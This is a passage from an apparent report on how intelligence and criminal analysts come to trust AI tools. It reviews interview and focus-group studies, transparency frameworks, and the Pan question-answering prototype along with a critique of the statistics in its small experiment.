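The study also did not collect stories in which trust stayed the same. If most tools in use at the time were opaque, participants would mention poor explanation in most stories about lost trust, even if it had seldom caused the loss. Finding the cause would also require knowing how many analysts used an opaque tool and kept trusting it. The incidents also predate today's language-model assistants. Users who didn't understand the older tools at least knew that they didn't, but a language model can give a fluent reason whenever someone asks, so its users may not realize that they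 don't understand it.

### Other people's use of the tool

Some participants gained or lost trust because of what other people did with the AI. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, went through the same 30 incidents and found 27 such interactions. ("Supradyadic" means going beyond the pair of one user and one machine.)

Seventeen of them took place before the participant used the AI. In ten, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped develop the AI, and in seven on how people had prepared its data. One participant lost trust because inexperienced analysts had to label training examples with no option to answer "I don't know".

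Seven interactions happened during use. In four, participants adjusted their trust in the AI after other people confirmed or contradicted an output without using the AI. In two, participants lost trust because colleagues had come to depend on the AI and no longer knew the subject well enough to notice its errors. In the seventh, a participant gained trust because he could shout across the hallway for technical help.

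The other three arose after the AI had been used. Two involved colleagues who misused outputs, and one involved a user who had no way to report problems to the developers. In one organisation, a proper analysis took a month or longer, and by then people had "latched on to" the AI's figure. The analysts had to tell those people that they had given their bosses the wrong number.

Dorton expresses the difference in a formula. The usual model treats a user's trust in an AI as f(v₁, …, vₘ), where each v is the level of a factor such as explainability or utility. He adds a term h for each interaction that other people have with the AI, which gives f(v₁, …, vₘ, h₁, …, hₙ). He doesn't specify the function f, so researchers can't use the formula to predict how much trust a change would produce, and can mainly use it to identify what else to measure.

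He also cautions that the interactions may concern the tool's fitness for its job more than trust, and that users who learn colleagues feed it bad data may simply conclude that it performs badly. He identified the themes himself, and another reader might have grouped the stories differently.

Even so, the stories suggest that an assistant's records should include people's actions as well as the software's. One participant could not tell whether the AI had missed something or had flagged it and a colleague had dismissed the flag. Suppose the Sorn assistant flagged the two missing landing ships on Monday and a night-shift analyst closed the alert. If the log stores only the software's actions, the day analyst will see an alert that nobody appears to have handled, or no alert at all. Recording the colleague's name and reason would show the day analyst who closed the alert and why.

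Dorton and colleagues later worked with submariners and developed the broader concept of systemic trust, in which trust depends on the people, the technology, the work and how these interact. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often study trust too narrowly and should use more naturalistic methods. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) makes a similar case about defence organisations. It argues that they often take a "rationalistic" approach to adopting AI, and recommends studying adoption where people use the AI. Both articles support watching analysts at work, but researchers still need to check whether a particular explanation helps analysts.

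### Asking groups of analysts what they value

A focus group brings several people together to discuss the same question. Typically, a facilitator asks each person to write down answers before anyone speaks, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the others' answers. The group then sorts the answers into clusters, names them and argues about which matter most. The argument is often the most useful part because people have to give reasons for their preferences. However, confident members can dominate the discussion, as happened in parts of the Turing Institute's exercise with senior officials.

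Secrecy makes such meetings hard to arrange. Researchers can meet experienced analysts in an unclassified setting at the Summer Conference on Applied Data Science, which the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences holds at North Carolina State University. The conference's long-term goal is to build a system that writes a tailored daily report for each analyst.

For *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community*, Block, Bookner and colleagues (2023) interviewed analysts at the 2022 conference about how information reaches them and where it goes. They first collected 143 papers and found that few researchers had studied real analysts' information this way. Their interview questions grew from two themes to nine, which was too many for an hour-long interview, so they merged some themes and dropped the one on interruptions.

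The interviewers asked what sets off a task, who sends the request and how much discussion it takes to find out what the person really wants to know. They deliberately didn't ask what features analysts wanted. Block and colleagues found that information passes informally as well as formally, and often follows professional networks, because the community is small and specialised. They call the results preliminary, since eight weeks left too little time for a full analysis. If the finding holds, an assistant's log will often be incomplete. For example, a colleague may have told the Sorn analyst over coffee to look at the customs records, and that conversation wouldn't appear in any search history.

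Researchers at the 2023 conference ran group exercises on what analysts need from their tools. *The Analyst's Hierarchy of Needs* (2024) reports that these needs formed a hierarchy. The researchers then used it in design activities to examine how meeting or neglecting needs at different levels affected satisfaction with proposed tools. They also considered the effects of regulations, team dynamics and workplace constraints.

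A hierarchy of needs helps designers decide what to fix first. If the Sorn analyst can't open the human source's report on the computer where she writes, a better explanation of why it ranked third won't make up for that, so designers should fix access before improving the explanation. But satisfaction with a proposed tool only weakly predicts how well people will work with the finished one, and analysts who volunteer for a summer of data science may be keener on new software than their colleagues.

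The Turing Institute in Britain consulted people involved in intelligence work for *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, a 2022 study led by Anna Knack. According to UKAuthority, the study found that technical explanations of machine learning tended to focus on the mathematics, and recommended tailoring explanations to the reader's expertise. For the ship classifier, a data scientist might want the error rates in haze and in clear weather, the Sorn analyst might want a note that today's count is unreliable, and an oversight body might ask which legal authority covered the images.

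The study also recommended that analysts help test prototypes of both the screens and the models. It called for standard language about machine learning and for data scientists to support analysts as a service. Knack noted the challenge of giving users the right amount of technical information about a model's performance, which affects whether they keep an appropriate level of trust.

Different readers' needs will matter for newer projects too. The University of Warwick's *New research consortium* announces a plan to build "explainable, defensible AI" that recommends which existing data analysts should review first and which new data to acquire. An analyst would want to know why the system ranked a report first, while someone who approves collection would need to know why existing data could not answer the question.

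### Turning a statement into a requirement

Interviews produce complaints and stories, which engineers can't test directly. MITRE addresses this by pairing examples from users with questions for a development team. The team has to write down its answers, how it will know that it has dealt with the problem, and a deadline for doing so.

One intelligence user lost trust in an AI because it mixed primary and secondary sources without distinguishing them. "In intelligence there is a big primary source vs secondary source distinction," the user said, and described trying without success to filter out the secondary ones. A team could work from that statement to a requirement in five steps:

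| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Statement | The AI mixed primary and secondary sources, and the user could not separate them |
| Need | The analyst must know whether a report's author had direct access to the information |
| Design question | How do users value different kinds of source, and how should the AI represent this? |
| Requirement | Every search result carries the label "first-hand", "second-hand" or "unknown", and the analyst can filter by label |
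| Test | Compare the labels with those that two senior analysts give to 200 reports |

The team now needs a pass mark. If the senior analysts judge 160 of the reports first-hand and 40 second-hand, an assistant that labelled every report "first-hand" would be right 80 per cent of the time but useless. The team should therefore set a separate mark for each type, for example at least 152 of the 160 first-hand reports and 36 of the 40 second-hand ones. It also has to limit the use of "unknown" by counting it as a miss whenever the senior analysts could tell which type a report was.

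A correct label may still not help analysts. The team could give them the Sorn file and ask how many independent reports say that marine officers have lost their leave. If the human source and the newspaper share an origin, the right answer is one. Analysts could still count two, even if both reports are correctly labelled "second-hand". The team would then learn that the assistant should also show when two reports share an origin, a requirement that neither the original complaint nor the label test would have uncovered.

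Other examples in MITRE's list lead to different requirements. One user abandoned a tool that returned too much, including junior analysts' comments on a report when the user wanted the report itself. Another criticised a dashboard that used only variables with readily available data and didn't list what it had left out. The first tool needed better filtering and the second needed a statement of its limits, though a rushed team might label both problems "explainability".

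### Three levels of transparency and ten themes of teamwork

After a few dozen interviews, a team may have hundreds of statements. A framework helps it to sort them and notice what is missing.

The situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014, divides what an automated system should show into three levels. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. Suppose the customs record about field-hospital supplies comes top of the Sorn search:

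| Level | Question | What the assistant could show beside the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system doing? | "Searching three databases for reports from the last 30 days on landing ships at Dorrin. Five shown, 400 below the cut-off." |
| 2 | Why is it doing that? | "This record ranks first because it mentions Dorrin and is the newest of the five." |
| 3 | What does it expect to happen? | "Removing the 30-day limit will probably add reports from last autumn. The order may change when new images arrive on Wednesday." |

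The first line corresponds to process transparency. The second gives a reason the analyst can dismiss at once, because the newest report isn't necessarily the most important. The third might lead her to last year's exercise.

Designers need to take care when applying Level 3 to a search tool. Chen and colleagues had in mind agents such as robots, which carry out plans, so explaining a plan includes forecasting its outcome. A search tool can forecast what another search would return, but it has no basis for forecasting what Taveria will do. An analyst could easily confuse the two kinds of forecast if they appeared side by side.

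Mercado and colleagues based their 2016 experiment on these levels. Participants chose between plans for unmanned vehicles, and the experimenters knew which plan was better. The gains in correct acceptance and rejection support the model for that kind of task, but analysts working on a mystery such as Sorn don't choose between two finished plans.

MITRE's ten themes of human-machine teaming cover the whole relationship between people and a system, including how developers build it. Patricia McDermott and colleagues published them in a 2018 guide for systems engineers.

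| Theme | What it calls for | Example for the Sorn assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Users can see what the system is doing | The search limits appear above the results |
| Predictability | Users can tell what it will do next | The analyst knows that the search will run again at 6 a.m. |
| Directing attention | The system points out what matters | It marks the eight days without images |
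| Exploring the solution space | The system helps users consider several answers | It sets the evidence against all three hypotheses |
| Adaptability | People and system can handle the unexpected | It suggests shipping records when cloud hides the port |
| Directability | Users can redirect the system | The analyst removes the 30-day limit |
| Calibrated trust | Users know when to rely on it | It warns that ship counts are poor in haze |
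| Common ground | Users and system share assumptions | It states that it doesn't count ferries as landing ships |
| Information presentation | Users can understand the display easily | Second-hand reports carry a plain label |
| Design process | Developers work with users throughout | Analysts try each prototype |

The list can expose a gap in the interviews. For example, trust didn't depend on predictability in any of the nine naval stories. One participant seemed to explain this by saying that submarine warfare deals with ambiguous information. But a tool can behave predictably even in an unpredictable environment, so an interviewer using the list could have asked about the tool separately.

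However, designers can't tell from a framework how much each theme matters. If they treat all ten as equally important, they may spend as much effort explaining when the next search will run as explaining where the evidence came from. They still need analysts to say which errors would do the most damage.

### Checking what analysts say against what they do

Interviews about memorable events will underestimate omissions, because people can recall only the problems they noticed. If an assistant leaves out a relevant report and nobody ever finds it, analysts have no incident to describe. Researchers can partly make up for this by planting a known report in a test collection, setting a search limit that excludes it, and seeing whether analysts realise that something is missing.

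The reasons people give for trusting an assistant may also have little to do with the quality of its answers. One user in MITRE's examples would trust an AI more if its interface looked "pretty sleek, user friendly, organized". Another gained confidence in an algorithm because its results were consistently imperfect. The second user had a point, since consistent errors are easier to allow for than erratic ones, but a sleek interface doesn't make answers more accurate. MITRE (2024) argues that trust matters partly because people work around or refuse a tool they don't trust, however well it performs. This is a good reason to find out what puts analysts off, but a requirement that only makes them more comfortable could add to over-reliance.

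Dstl tried controlled experiments and found them less helpful than it had hoped. Its researchers could measure whether answers were right, how fast analysts worked, what proportion of their words had intelligence value, how their heart rates changed and how demanding they found the task. But few military staff were free to take part, getting permission took a long time, and the tests might not produce enough data for statistical significance.

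A rough calculation shows how serious the last problem is. Suppose analysts answer 60 per cent of questions correctly without an explanation and 70 per cent with one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experiment needs about 350 independent answers in each group. Twenty analysts could produce that many by answering 17 or 18 questions each, but answers from the same person aren't independent, so the experiment would need more. Most agencies couldn't collect that many answers from half-day exercises like the Sorn question.

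Dstl responded by combining methods. Its researchers watched and talked to experts using old systems and new AI, then repeatedly tried out changes and collected feedback. They suggest giving users the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire on how demanding a task feels, before an AI is introduced and at intervals afterwards. They also value users' opinions even when people misjudge their own performance. This approach can show that a tool frustrates analysts, but not whether their judgements have improved.

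Dstl's difficulties apply most strongly to experiments on whole assessments, where nobody may ever learn the right answer. They apply much less to narrow questions whose answers the experimenter controls, such as whether analysts notice a 30-day limit or recognise that two reports are really one. Each of these questions takes minutes to test, and the interviews can supply them. Even a clear result would not show whether people behave the same way under a real deadline.

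Designers could look for that behaviour in a trial at analysts' own desks by logging who opens the source labels and what they do next. But Dstl advises researchers to assure analysts that nobody is reviewing their performance, and to be strictly accountable for keeping that promise. Researchers who logged every click would find that hard unless they removed names and kept the data from managers.

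## Pan: a question-answering assistant built from interviews with analysts

Pan is a prototype assistant for criminal intelligence analysts, who help investigators work out how people, phones, vehicles and events are connected. An analyst types a question such as "Who has phoned this number?", and Pan searches a database and answers in a sentence or two. Sam Hepenstal of Dstl and researchers at Middlesex University in London designed Pan from cognitive task analysis interviews. They then compared two groups of analysts, one that could see how Pan searched and one that could not. They published this work between 2019 and 2023, so it predates most experience with language-model assistants.

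Criminal analysts have to account for their methods much as intelligence analysts do, but they may have to do so in court. One analyst interviewed for Pan said a senior colleague thought none of her team could defend evidence that began with an algorithm.

### The Algorithmic Transparency Framework

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant whether Person A and Person B are linked, and it answers, "No link found." This could mean that the database contains no link between them, or that the software looked only for direct links. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations*, use this exchange to show how the search an analyst has in mind can differ from the one the software runs.

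Hepenstal, Kodagoda and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a framework for such cases, with defence intelligence in mind, in *Algorithmic transparency of conversational agents*. Under their Algorithmic Transparency Framework, transparency has two parts. A system should explain its results, usually by displaying the data behind them, and it should let users inspect and verify its goals and constraints in a form suited to them and their task.

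In the example, the goal is to find a path between two people, and the constraint might be that the search stops after three steps. Showing the data can't reveal that constraint. When a search finds nothing, the screen is empty whether the software searched everything or almost nothing.

Makers of everyday chatbots had little reason to deal with this problem, because their users usually notice a bad answer. IKEA's chatbot Anna, in use from 2005 to 2015, could mistake "I want you to pick it up" for a question about collecting an order from a shop. A customer who wanted a sofa taken away would see the mistake at once, but an analyst who reads "No link found" can't tell from that answer whether the assistant misunderstood the question.

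### From four interviews to 658 questions

The researchers interviewed four analysts for an hour each, using the critical decision method, to find out what analysts ask during an investigation. Three had worked in policing and one had a background in defence intelligence.

One analyst recalled a kidnapping in which a neighbour had become suspicious and a witness had seen a vulnerable man being bundled into a car. The researchers used such statements to work out which questions a computer could have answered at that point, such as who lived at the address and whether police records marked the man as vulnerable. They also wrote the answers that would have let the analyst carry on.

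This produced 658 questions. An earlier paper, *What are you thinking?* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), reports "over 500", so the collection seems to have grown. In four hours of interviews, 658 questions would be nearly three a minute, far more than the analysts can have spoken aloud. The questions are the researchers' reconstruction of what the analysts needed to know. They are probably close to the analysts' needs, but not necessarily to the words an analyst would type.

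The researchers sorted the questions using the recognition-primed decision model, which Gary Klein first developed from a study of fire commanders. The model divides the recognition that experienced people rely on into four parts. They notice cues that make a situation familiar, and recognising it brings to mind goals they can plausibly achieve, expectancies about what should happen next, and a typical action. If an expectancy is wrong, they have reason to doubt that they recognised the situation correctly.

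Here are three of the questions from the kidnapping, as Hepenstal and colleagues sorted them:

| Question | Goal | Cue | Expectancy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who are the victim's associates? | Find associates | Victim's name | The victim knows the offenders | Search for people connected to the name |
| Does the victim have previous convictions? | Find convictions | Victim's name | Someone has targeted the victim before | Search for convictions directly linked to the name |
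| What calls have involved the victim's phone? | Find calls | Phone number | The victim has made or received recent calls | Search for calls involving the number |

The researchers also noted why the analyst wanted each answer and what it was for. For example, an analyst looks for associates to find possible suspects, so that investigators can make inquiries about them.

Three of the four parts carry over to software fairly easily. A cue becomes an input, an action becomes a search and a goal becomes a type of answer, such as a count or a list. The fourth part, the expectancy, loses most of its content. The analyst's expectancy, "The victim knows the offenders", is a belief about the crime, but in Pan every question has the same expectancy, that the data exists. Pan can therefore report that it found no associates, but not that this is surprising for a kidnapping, which the analyst still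 has to notice.

### Grouping the questions into intentions

Programmers of ordinary chatbots write a separate procedure for each "intention", such as booking a flight or reading out a diary. Analysts ask too many kinds of question for this to work well. The Pan team instead wrote small modules, each handling one goal, cue, expectancy or action, and used a mathematical technique called formal concept analysis to find which modules belong together.

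The technique starts from a table of objects and their attributes. For any set of objects A, let A′ be the set of attributes they all share. For any set of attributes B, let B′ be the set of objects that have every attribute in B. A concept is a pair (A, B) for which A′ = B and B′ = A. This means the objects in A share exactly the attributes in B, and no other object has all of those attributes. In Pan, the objects are questions and the attributes are modules.

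A small invented table shows how this works. It leaves out the cue and expectancy modules, which all four questions share.

| Question | Goal: count | Goal: list | Action: direct links | Action: shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How many vehicles does Person A own? | Yes | | Yes | |
| 2. How many phones does Person B own? | Yes | | Yes | |
| 3. What vehicles are owned by Person A? | | Yes | Yes | |
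| 4. What vehicles are connected to Person A? | | Yes | | Yes |

Questions 1 and 2 form a concept because they share a goal and an action, and no other question has both. Pan can run this concept because no part is missing. Questions 1, 2 and 3 also form a concept, but they share only the search for direct links. Without a goal, Pan couldn't determine whether to return a number or a list. The table contains three complete intentions: questions 1 and 2 together, question 3, and question 4. The researchers obtained ten complete intentions from the 658 real questions.

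Suppose an analyst asks, "How many vehicles are connected to Person A?" The table has no intention that combines a count with a shortest path, but Pan has a module for each. Pan lets the user choose the two modules from menus, then recalculates the concepts with the new combination included. This makes Pan less brittle than a chatbot with a fixed list of tasks, though it still can't do anything for which nobody has written a module.

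The researchers considered having software translate each question directly into a database query, which would have been more flexible. They decided against it partly because they saw no clear way to show the analyst how the software had interpreted an ambiguous word such as "linked". A module has a fixed meaning, so a programmer can describe it once in plain English.

### What four other analysts wanted explained

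Before building the prototype, the researchers asked four other analysts, each with more than ten years' experience, what they would need to understand about its answers. The analysts read scripted exchanges with the assistant. In one, the user asked whether any suspects were connected to a man called James White. The assistant named two men who had been suspects in an assault on him, and added "Concept match confidence = 0.92".

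In a second version, the assistant also explained that it had looked only for the shortest path between White and each suspect and would miss more complex connections. Every analyst saw both versions, and half saw the second version first. The researchers used the versions to start a discussion and did not test one against the other.

One researcher divided the interviews into 114 statements and grouped them by the part of the assistant they concerned and the kind of help the analyst wanted. The numbers in brackets show how many of the four analysts asked for each kind of help.

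| Part of the assistant | What analysts wanted |
|---|---|
| The people and things it picked out of the question | Clarify and verify that these are the right ones (3) |
| Its interpretation of the question | Clarify it in plain language (3); help with what to ask next (2) |
| The search and other processes | Help with what to do next (4); verify them (4); clarify them (3); explore them (2); justify them (2) |
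| The data | Clarify its source, date and structure (3) |
| The answer | Clarify it (4); justify it (4); explore it further (2) |

Hepenstal and colleagues report that all four analysts found the confidence score misleading and confusing. The score measured how well the question matched one of Pan's intentions, but one analyst thought that it related to "the data itself, not the classification". An analyst might make the same mistake with the score of 0.82 in the Sorn file. The researchers left the score out of Pan and had it display its interpretation of the question in words.

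None of the analysts wanted to know how the classifier worked, except to learn how to phrase a question. Feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP would have explained why the classifier chose a particular search, which these analysts hadn't asked about. They needed to know which search Pan had chosen, because an analyst can correct a wrong choice without knowing why the software made it.

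The analysts may have emphasised the search partly because the researchers had just shown them a description of one. In a similar interview during the later experiment, what people had seen seemed to influence what they asked for. Analysts shown descriptions of Pan's processes wanted to know about limits, such as "what hasn't been picked up", while those shown only the data asked where it came from. Hepenstal and colleagues take both sets of answers as support for their framework, but they also suggest that analysts may not ask about a search's limits until someone shows them that it has some. If so, designers can't rely on users to request this information.

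### Tracing a question through Pan

The finished prototype holds its data as a knowledge graph, in which people, phones, vehicles and events are points and the relationships between them are lines. Suppose the graph contains these invented facts:

- Person A shares a flat with Person B, who drives a white van.
- Person A phoned a garage whose owner bought the same van last month.
- The garage owner's brother has a grey car.

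The analyst types, "What vehicles are connected to Person A?" Pan then works through these steps:

1. It recognises "Person A" as an individual in the database and "vehicles" as a class of thing. It displays the individual's identifier, so that the analyst can check that this is the right person.
2. It replaces the particulars with general labels, so the question becomes something like "what class are connected to instance". A question about another person and their phones would then look almost the same to the classifier.
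3. The classifier picks one of the ten intentions. In this case the intention combines a list as the goal with a shortest-path search as the action.
4. Each part of the intention runs its module. The modules write a query in SPARQL, a language for searching such graphs, and process what comes back.
5. Pan answers in a short sentence that names the white van and the relationships supporting the answer. The analyst can display these as a network graph, rearrange it, open the details of any point and add results from other questions.
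6. If the analyst clicks a light-bulb icon, Pan opens what its designers call its "brain". This lists the cues it took from the question and describes the goals and constraints of each module it ran.

The network graph shows Person A, the flatmate and the van. It omits the route through the garage because Pan returns only the shortest path. It also omits the grey car, which is four steps away, because Pan stops after three. An analyst who saw only the graph might conclude that the van concerned only the flatmate and never find out about the garage. The description of the shortest-path module includes a warning that Pan will not find longer paths or consider several routes.

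How much an analyst needs the description depends on the question. The researchers distinguished three levels of complexity:

| Example | How Pan searches | What makes it hard to guess |
|---|---|---|
| What vehicles are owned by Person A? | Direct links only | Very little, because the pattern and the rule never change |
| What vehicles are connected to Person A? | Shortest path, up to three steps | The path varies in length, although the rule stays the same |
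| What people are similar to Person A? | Clusters of similar records | Both the pattern and the rule for clustering depend on the input |

The researchers set aside a fifth of the 658 questions, or about 132, to test the classifier. It matched more than 99 per cent of them to the right intention, making at most one mistake. However, the researchers had derived both the training and the test questions from the same interviews, and some intentions had many more examples than others, so the test is weaker evidence of how Pan would handle questions from an analyst who phrased things differently.

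Each of Pan's descriptions belongs to a module that ran, so they are not post-hoc explanations. This is a good basis for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it. If a programmer raised the search limit from three steps to four without updating the text, Pan would describe its search incorrectly. Designers could avoid this by having the software fill in the number from the setting that controls the search.

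Pan's classifier also retrains when an analyst confirms that an intention answered a question or picks a better one. The same words could therefore trigger a different search later, which is a problem for an analyst who has to repeat her steps for a court. Hepenstal and colleagues hope that consistent descriptions will reduce the problem, since she can see which search Pan ran each time. To reproduce the old answer, she would also need a record of the earlier version of Pan and its data.

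### A gun sale and an unknown phone

In the third study in the 2021 article, working analysts used Pan in an investigation. *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2023) gives a statistical analysis of what appears to be the same exercise. Both papers describe ten analysts from the same organisations, and both quote Analyst 4 making the same remark 14 minutes and 15 seconds into the session. They should therefore count as one experiment, not as a result and its replication.

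The ten analysts came from the British police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service. All had at least three years' full-time experience in a role involving network analysis. The researchers paired analysts with similar backgrounds and split each pair between two groups of five. Both groups could see Pan's answers and the network graph, and one group could also open the descriptions of Pan's processes.

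The case was fictional but based on a real one. Someone had used a phone, labelled IDMOB1, to send the text "I'll buy the gun" to a criminal called Dan Govey, who had links to an organised crime group, DGX Bodywork. The analysts had to form a plausible hypothesis about who owned IDMOB1. The evidence didn't prove who the owner was, but the researchers expected analysts to consider Paul Richards, who was connected to both the phone and the group.

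Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, analysts took part by video call. They watched Pan on a shared screen and told a researcher what to ask it. The researcher asked the first question, introduced the system and then followed a script, asking analysts what they were considering, what concerned them and what they wanted to ask next. Analysts asked Pan an average of 14 questions each.

The researchers transcribed the sessions and coded what the analysts said. "Ok, so Susan owns the phone" counted as understanding of the scenario because it correctly described the data on the screen. "Paul does have a shortest path connection to bodyworks" counted as understanding of the system because it reflected how Pan had searched. The researchers converted the counts to rates per ten minutes. They also counted "meaningful delays", gaps of more than three minutes between questions.

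All ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported. Those who could open the process descriptions understood the system better, misunderstood it less and had fewer long delays than those who could not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the scenario.

The analysts' comments suggest how the descriptions helped. Analyst 4 first assumed that if Pan found no shortest path between Paul Richards and DGX Bodywork, no path existed. Ten seconds later, after opening the description, the analyst said, "but it is only looking for three. Oh right", and decided to explore outward from Richards instead. Analyst 1 learned that asking for "associated" people returned only direct links, and asked whether "connection" would give a looser search.

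All five analysts without the descriptions misunderstood Pan's search at some point. Analyst 3 thought "connections" included every indirect link, which, according to Hepenstal and colleagues, led the analyst to form a misinformed hypothesis and dismiss an important potential suspect. Analyst 2 dismissed one person in the case, Susan Leech, as "a red herring" after overlooking further connections between Richards and Govey. These two cases come closest to showing that a hidden search limit can damage a judgement. Both analysts still met the standard of a "plausible hypothesis", as did everyone else, which shows how generous that standard was.

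### How well the statistics hold up

Hepenstal and colleagues tested five hypotheses, each predicting that the group with process descriptions would do better. They used one-tailed t-tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction, with a significance threshold of 0.05.

Each of the five tests could give a false positive, so the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01. The last column shows roughly what two-tailed tests, which look for a difference in either direction, would have given.

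| Prediction for the group with descriptions | p, one-tailed | Below 0.05? | Below 0.01? | p, two-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More understanding of the system | 0.042 | Yes | No | 0.084 |
| Less misunderstanding of the system | 0.005 | Yes | Yes | 0.010 |
| Fewer delays of over three minutes | 0.009 | Yes | Yes | 0.018 |
| More understanding of the scenario | 0.485 | No | No | 0.970 |
| Less misunderstanding of the scenario | 0.364 | No | No | 0.728 |

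With the correction, the finding on system understanding is no longer significant, but those on misunderstanding and delays still are. If the tests are also two-tailed, the result for misunderstanding is right at the threshold and the result for delays is not significant. Two-tailed tests would have suited this experiment better, because the researchers cite work suggesting that transparency can harm users' insight, and a one-tailed test in favour of transparency can't detect that.

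With only five analysts in each group, the experiment can support few firm conclusions. Even if every analyst in one group had outscored every analyst in the other, an exact test on their ranks would give a one-tailed p-value of 1 in 252, or 0.004. A t-test with groups this small reaches 0.05 only when the averages differ by about 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect. Hepenstal and colleagues use the groups' similar understanding of the scenario to argue that they were equally good at reading the network graph, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

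The measure of system understanding partly tested whether analysts had read the text. Analysts who have just read the words "shortest path" are more likely to say them, and the researchers counted such remarks as understanding. Converting counts to rates may also have helped the group with descriptions, who finished sooner. Three insightful remarks in 20 minutes make a rate of 1.5 per ten minutes, while the same three in 30 minutes make a rate of 1. For misunderstanding, the conversion works against the faster group, which makes that result more convincing.

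People also had to judge what counted as understanding. The researchers followed coding rules, but a coder could often have guessed an analyst's group from the transcript, because only one group talked about the descriptions. It would have been useful to have a second coder code the remarks with those clues removed.

The result for delays depends on few long delays. The researchers report that 132 questions, over 90 per cent of the total, came within three minutes of the one before, which leaves at most 14 across all ten analysts. They appear to have chosen the three-minute limit after seeing how the delays were distributed, and a limit of two or four minutes might have given a different result. Still, analysts without descriptions accounted for every long delay after the first six minutes, and what they said during these delays showed that they were confused about how Pan had found its information.

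Finally, the researcher who operated Pan also talked to the analysts throughout. Using one operator kept differences in typing and computer skill out of the results. But the operator knew which analysts had the descriptions and what the researchers hoped to find, and the length of a delay depended partly on how long the operator and analyst talked. A slightly more encouraging tone with one group could have affected the delays and the analysts' remarks. Hepenstal and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, single scenario, short sessions and Pan's restricted abilities, and note that they couldn't assess how usable Pan was.

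The evidence most strongly supports the finding that analysts who could read about Pan's limits were less likely to misunderstand its search than analysts who had to guess. This is unsurprising. It is unclear whether they also reached better judgements, because the case had no definite right answer and everyone's hypothesis was plausible.

### Right answers that analysts misread

Neither paper reports that Pan gave a wrong answer during the exercise. When it found no path within three steps, there was none. Analysts made mistakes when they treated a correct answer to a narrow question as the answer to a broader one.

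The experiment didn't test over-reliance, because there were no known wrong outputs for analysts to accept. It didn't measure under-reliance either, since the researchers didn't count how often analysts accepted or rejected right answers. Its results therefore aren't evidence that process descriptions protect analysts against a faulty assistant.

They might protect against some faults. If the classifier mistook "What vehicles are connected to Person A?" for a question about direct links, the "brain" display would show that Pan had considered only direct links, and an analyst who read it would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. But if the database had merged two men called Paul Richards into one record, Pan would run exactly the search it described and return a convincing path through a person who didn't exist. The accurate description might make the false result seem more reliable.

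An experiment could include both kinds of error. If ten of an analyst's 40 questions led to wrong answers, five from misread questions and five from faulty records, the researchers could compare how many of each the two groups accepted. Descriptions would probably help with the misread questions and do little or nothing about the faulty records, but nobody has run this test with Pan.

Analysts may catch faulty records because they know the subject well. In a follow-on study, Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed six defence intelligence analysts about how they use and gain expertise. Like the practitioners in SCSP's workshops, the researchers warn that analysts could lose expertise if software processed reports for them, extracting names and events straight into a database. Pan needs such a database. If an agency filled it automatically, its analysts might understand every search but no longer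 know the material well enough to doubt the result. The researchers suggest visual displays to help analysts build this background knowledge in another way, but have not shown that these can replace reading.

### Why a search's limits affect a hypothesis

The data-frame model of sensemaking, which Klein and colleagues set out in 2006 and 2007, helps explain why a small fact about a search can matter so much. A frame is an explanatory structure, such as a story or a map, that connects pieces of data. People form a frame from the data they have, then use it to decide which data to look for next and how to interpret it. They can add detail to a frame, question it when something doesn't fit, or replace it.

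In the gun case, an analyst might adopt the frame that Paul Richards bought the gun through DGX Bodywork. This frame predicts a connection between him and the group, so the analyst asks Pan for one. If Pan answers "No link found" and the analyst believes that it searched everything, the missing link counts against the frame. If the analyst knows that Pan stopped after three steps, the frame is still plausible, and the obvious response is to search further out, as Analyst 4 did.

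A calculation with invented figures shows how different these conclusions can be. Suppose the analyst initially thinks Richards is as likely to work with the group as not. If he does, there is a 90 per cent chance that the database contains a path between them. If he doesn't, there is still a 10 per cent chance that it contains one through some innocent connection.

If an analyst thinks that Pan searched everything, they might put the chance of it finding no path at 10 per cent if Richards works with the group and 90 per cent if he doesn't. When Pan finds no path, the analyst's probability that Richards works with the group falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent.

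Now suppose that only a third of such paths are short enough for Pan to find. The chance that Pan finds a path is 30 per cent if Richards works with the group and about 3 per cent if he doesn't. The chances of finding nothing are 70 and 97 per cent, so when Pan finds nothing, the probability that he works with the group falls only to 42 per cent. The same three words on the screen can therefore justify nearly dropping a suspect or hardly changing one's mind, depending on what share of the paths Pan can find.

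The effect is greatest when an assistant finds nothing, because when Pan does return a path, the analyst can inspect every link in it. This fits the experiment, in which analysts without process descriptions understood direct searches well from the network graph but struggled with searches whose limits the graph didn't show.

### The objection from mental load

Hepenstal and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, that transparency can harm insight by giving people more to think about. An analyst following a suspect through a network has to remember names, dates and half-formed ideas, and each description she stops to read takes attention away from them. Springer and Whittaker (2019), whom the 2021 article quotes, found that transparency is sometimes "distracting and undermines simple heuristics users form about system operation". A rough rule such as "Pan finds links between people" is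 wrong in detail but easy to use, and it may be good enough for most questions.

The Pan team replies that the form of an explanation matters as well as the amount. They expected analysts to more easily recognise descriptions arranged by goals, cues, expectancies and actions, because analysts already think about their own searches this way. The shorter delays fit that expectation. Reading the descriptions took some time, but analysts who could check what Pan had done spent less time puzzling over it.

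However, everyone who had process descriptions had them in this form. The researchers would have needed a third group, given the same facts in a plain paragraph, to find out whether the recognition-primed decision model made the descriptions easier to use. They also didn't measure mental load directly, for example with the NASA Task Load Index. The load was also kept low because the researchers limited Pan to ten processes to avoid overwhelming people, and the operator did the typing and clicking.

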